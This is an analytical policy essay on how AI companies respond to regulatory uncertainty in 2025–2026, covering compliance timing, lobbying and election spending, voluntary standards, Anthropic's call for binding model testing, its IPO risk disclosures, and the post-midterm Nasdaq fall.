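With discounting, the two choices cost the same at a hazard rate of about 0.107. Nobody can estimate the hazard that precisely, so a company in the middle row would do better to look for a way to make the retrofit cheaper. If spending $2 million now on detailed logs and easily replaceable safeguards cut the later cost from $30 million to $18 million, the company's expected total would be about $7.7 million, which is less than either building or waiting would cost.

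The company also has to guess what the strict rule will require. If the early work has a 30 percent chance of being the wrong kind, building now costs $12.8 million on average instead of $10 million, and waiting is clearly cheaper. Europe's missing technical standards create this kind of doubt, so even a company that is sure the AI Act's duties will eventually apply may sensibly put off the work.

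The calculation counts safeguards only as a compliance cost. A safeguard may also prevent an injury, a resulting lawsuit, and perhaps the scandal that would have led to the strict rule, so a company that relied on these figures alone would build too few safeguards.

### Preemption and election money

A company can also try to influence whether the rules last. The AI industry's main effort in 2025, which has so far failed, was to get Congress to preempt state laws. Companies would then have had to plan for one possible reversal instead of fifty.

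Winning preemption would also be risky for companies. If a later Congress replaced a lenient federal statute with a strict one, they would have no lenient state to move to.

The industry also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

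Donors probably got something for their money, including a shorter review period in the June order, but they did not prevent the export controls or a Democratic Congress. In June, the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures, which advises startups on politics, predicted in *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* that campaign donations and attack ads would not be nearly enough to stop new rules. It called the current environment "probably the most permissive it will ever be".

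The effect of election spending is hard to measure. Political committees prefer to back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so a high success rate is little evidence that their money helped. An AI company's support may even hurt a candidate, since most Americans say they have little or no trust in the people who run these companies.

### Executives who missed Biden's rules

By late June 2026, some people who had wanted the government to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Politico interviews in which executives at frontier AI companies said the administration's ad hoc controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Biden's reporting order did not let officials pull a model off the market within a day.

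Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Lekas wanted to avoid requiring a license for each release. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, described the existing system as "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said it amounted to a near-total moratorium on new releases.

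The executives' complaint is more persuasive than Khan's because, unlike Khan, they had no obvious reason to prefer Biden's approach. But they spoke to Politico in the worst week of the dispute, when Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI had just limited its launch, and they might have answered differently in August.

Other executives may have agreed but kept quiet. An adviser to several large developers described them as "walking on eggshells", and industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

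### Voluntary standards meant to prevent a law

Another strategy is to fix enough of a problem that a law seems unnecessary. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall steeply. Writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra suggested that such measures may help prevent new taxes on the industry.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programs that companies had joined, then measured how much regulation each group wanted. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less keen on strict laws, but only if nearly every company in the industry had joined.

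The activists are the most surprising of the three, because they have spent time on the issue and might be expected to see a modest program as a trick. The condition about participation is more useful for AI. The White House accord has six signatories, but they do not include Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Signing is also easier than complying. If each signatory independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promises in a given year, the chance that all six do so that year is only about 74 percent.

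The experiments also measured people's reactions to a program that is new to them and has not failed. A company that breaks its own published standard may be worse off than one that never had a standard, because its critics can say that voluntary measures have been tried. That may explain why the accord has not stopped members of Congress from promoting three strict bills.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the same strategy as a game between a company, activists and a regulator. Without a regulator, activists may boycott the company to make it regulate itself, so the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company and helps the activists. With a regulator, the company regulates itself to prevent a law, and the activists continue the boycott to get one. By this reasoning, it would have made sense for advocacy groups to ask for binding standards in September,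 even if they expected some improvement from voluntary promises.

### Asking for binding rules early

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different approach on 10 June 2026, when he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress require independent testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Companies would have to report serious incidents in these four areas promptly and protect their models against theft.

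Amodei argues that binding rules would have been a mistake a few years earlier. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected models to become dangerous but didn't know how, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The disclosures would then supply the evidence for narrower, stricter laws. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos showed that it was time for those laws. He adds that much tougher measures may be necessary later.

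A company that helps write a rule also knows better what the rule will require. In the retrofit example, removing the 30 percent chance of doing the wrong work saves about $2.8 million, which is more than many companies would gain by delaying the rule for a year.

This strategy has had mixed results. In California, SB 53 took the place of the stricter SB 1047 for a while, but the state's two laws on AI auditing followed a year later. Early disclosure rules may have delayed stricter ones or, as Amodei says was the intent, prepared the way for them.

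The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models two days after Amodei published the essay. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Anthropic had raised "the regulatory temperature in Washington", according to Just Security. Thierer also condemned the government's action.

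The essay probably did not cause the controls, because officials were responding to a specific warning about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's years of warnings may well have made them quicker to believe that warning. Amodei had asked for a government power limited to four named risks, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The June controls had neither the limit nor the protections, so a company that asks for regulation can't count on getting the version it described.

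### Building to the strictest jurisdiction

A company that sells in many places can build one product that meets the strictest rules among them. Carmakers have often done this with California's emissions rules, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford popularized the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow European rules worldwide. Building one product makes sense when maintaining separate versions would cost more than meeting the strictest rules everywhere.

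Chatbots are a good candidate for a single product across states. Tusk Ventures lists Washington, Oregon, Maine, Idaho and Nebraska among the states that have passed bills on what chatbots can say and do, and it would be awkward to give a teenager who moves from Idaho to Nebraska a different product. Insurance is easier still, because 24 states have adopted model rules on AI written by the national association of state insurance regulators, so a company selling software to insurers can build for most of those states at once.

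The strictest rules are often the least stable. A company that prepared early for Colorado's original AI Act or the European Union's high-risk rules would have paid for compliance work it did not need yet, or would never need. It might still have gained customers who wanted the extra assurance.

The strategy also needs a standard that a company can meet. A company cannot design a data center that complies with a town's ban on all data centers. The June export controls had the same problem, because Anthropic could not have built Fable 5 to meet a threshold that the government had not published.

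### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, so their filings are a useful guide to what they worry about. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, takes up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

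The length of a company's list of risks is a weak measure of danger. Lawyers include risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, and they have more reason to add a risk than to omit one. Anthropic also sells itself to customers as the careful AI company, so a long list of warnings fits its marketing.

Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its own business. If six developers each had a 2 percent chance a year of causing such an incident, the chance that at least one would do so is about 11.4 percent. If Anthropic cut its own risk to zero, the total would fall only to about 9.6 percent, so most of its exposure to a backlash would come from its competitors.

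The filing also covers local opposition to data centers, which could bring new requirements or charges. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights a warning that Anthropic's views on safety could themselves lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company won in a district court, but a divided appeals panel upheld the "supply chain risk" label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported a warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whatever the courts decide. Like investors, customers may respond to political uncertainty by waiting.

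Companies usually insure against rare disasters. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, developers have to bear much of that risk themselves, which gives them another reason to care about which rules are in place before an accident.

### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

Investors seemed to react badly to Democrats winning Congress. Two days later, on 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent in its worst day since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 9 percent and the chipmaker AMD 17 percent.

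Many analysts blamed the election for the Nasdaq's fall. In a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), market strategist Michael O'Rourke pointed to Democratic victories in races for governor and predicted a slowdown in data center construction. The analysts worried mostly about permits and electricity, not about the testing or licensing of models. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) also links the fall to the new Congress, but notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

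Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, described the stock market's fall on Thursday, 5 November, as a delayed reaction to fears that new governors would pause data centers. The timing makes this explanation less convincing, because investors already knew most of the results on Wednesday, when the Nasdaq rose by more than 1 percent and the Dow Jones index had its best day since April 2025. However, AI-related shares fell on Wednesday while the wider market rose, which supports the explanation.

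Investors had other reasons to sell. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money, and the Nasdaq had already fallen sharply several times since mid-October. By Thursday night it was nearly 12 percent below its record of 6 October, and a little over half of that loss had come before Thursday. Conlon, Leask and colleagues (2026), in *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory*, reported that shares in the chipmaker Qualcomm fell 13 percent after it issued a weak forecast on Wednesday. They also quoted analysts at MRB Partners who saw a "shakeout among the most speculative parts" of the AI boom and thought the election would make it worse.

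A rough calculation also suggests that politics was only part of the cause. Suppose investors expected a data center slowdown to cut Nvidia's value by 30 percent. For politics alone to explain the 9 percent fall, they must have raised the probability of a slowdown by 30 percentage points in one day, even though there was no new election result of comparable importance that day. It seems more likely that the vote gave nervous investors another reason to sell shares they already thought were expensive.

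### Whether companies want rules or protection from competitors

Critics often suspect that a company asking for regulation wants to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Tusk Ventures openly advises AI companies to propose standards that their products meet, "ideally only your product", and calls the result a "regulatory moat".

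Compliance costs can favor large companies even when the rules give them no special treatment. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and half of revenue for a startup with $40 million. The startup could go out of business even if its product is safer.

Amodei's proposal would avoid the simplest version of this problem because it applies only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most startups. But a threshold still protects the companies already above it from the next company to reach it. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold, so legislators would have to keep raising it or accept that the rules cover companies they never meant to include.

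The proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, a power that a company interested only in keeping out competitors would probably not include. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want rules for its rivals, because their accidents could lead to regulation of the whole industry. This motive is self-interested, but the public would also benefit from fewer accidents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. That duty leaves its directors a lot of freedom.

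A company's motive doesn't determine whether its proposal is good. Drug companies benefit from an approval system that is expensive for newcomers, and patients benefit from it too. To check whether a rule would protect existing companies from competition, legislators could ask what it would cost a new developer with an equally safe model, and whether an independent body, not the companies, sets the tests. They should also look at what a company leaves out of its proposal. Amodei says that AI may one day need controls more like those on nuclear materials, but he does not propose them yet. A company's interests and the public's are most likely to diverge over when such controls become necessary.
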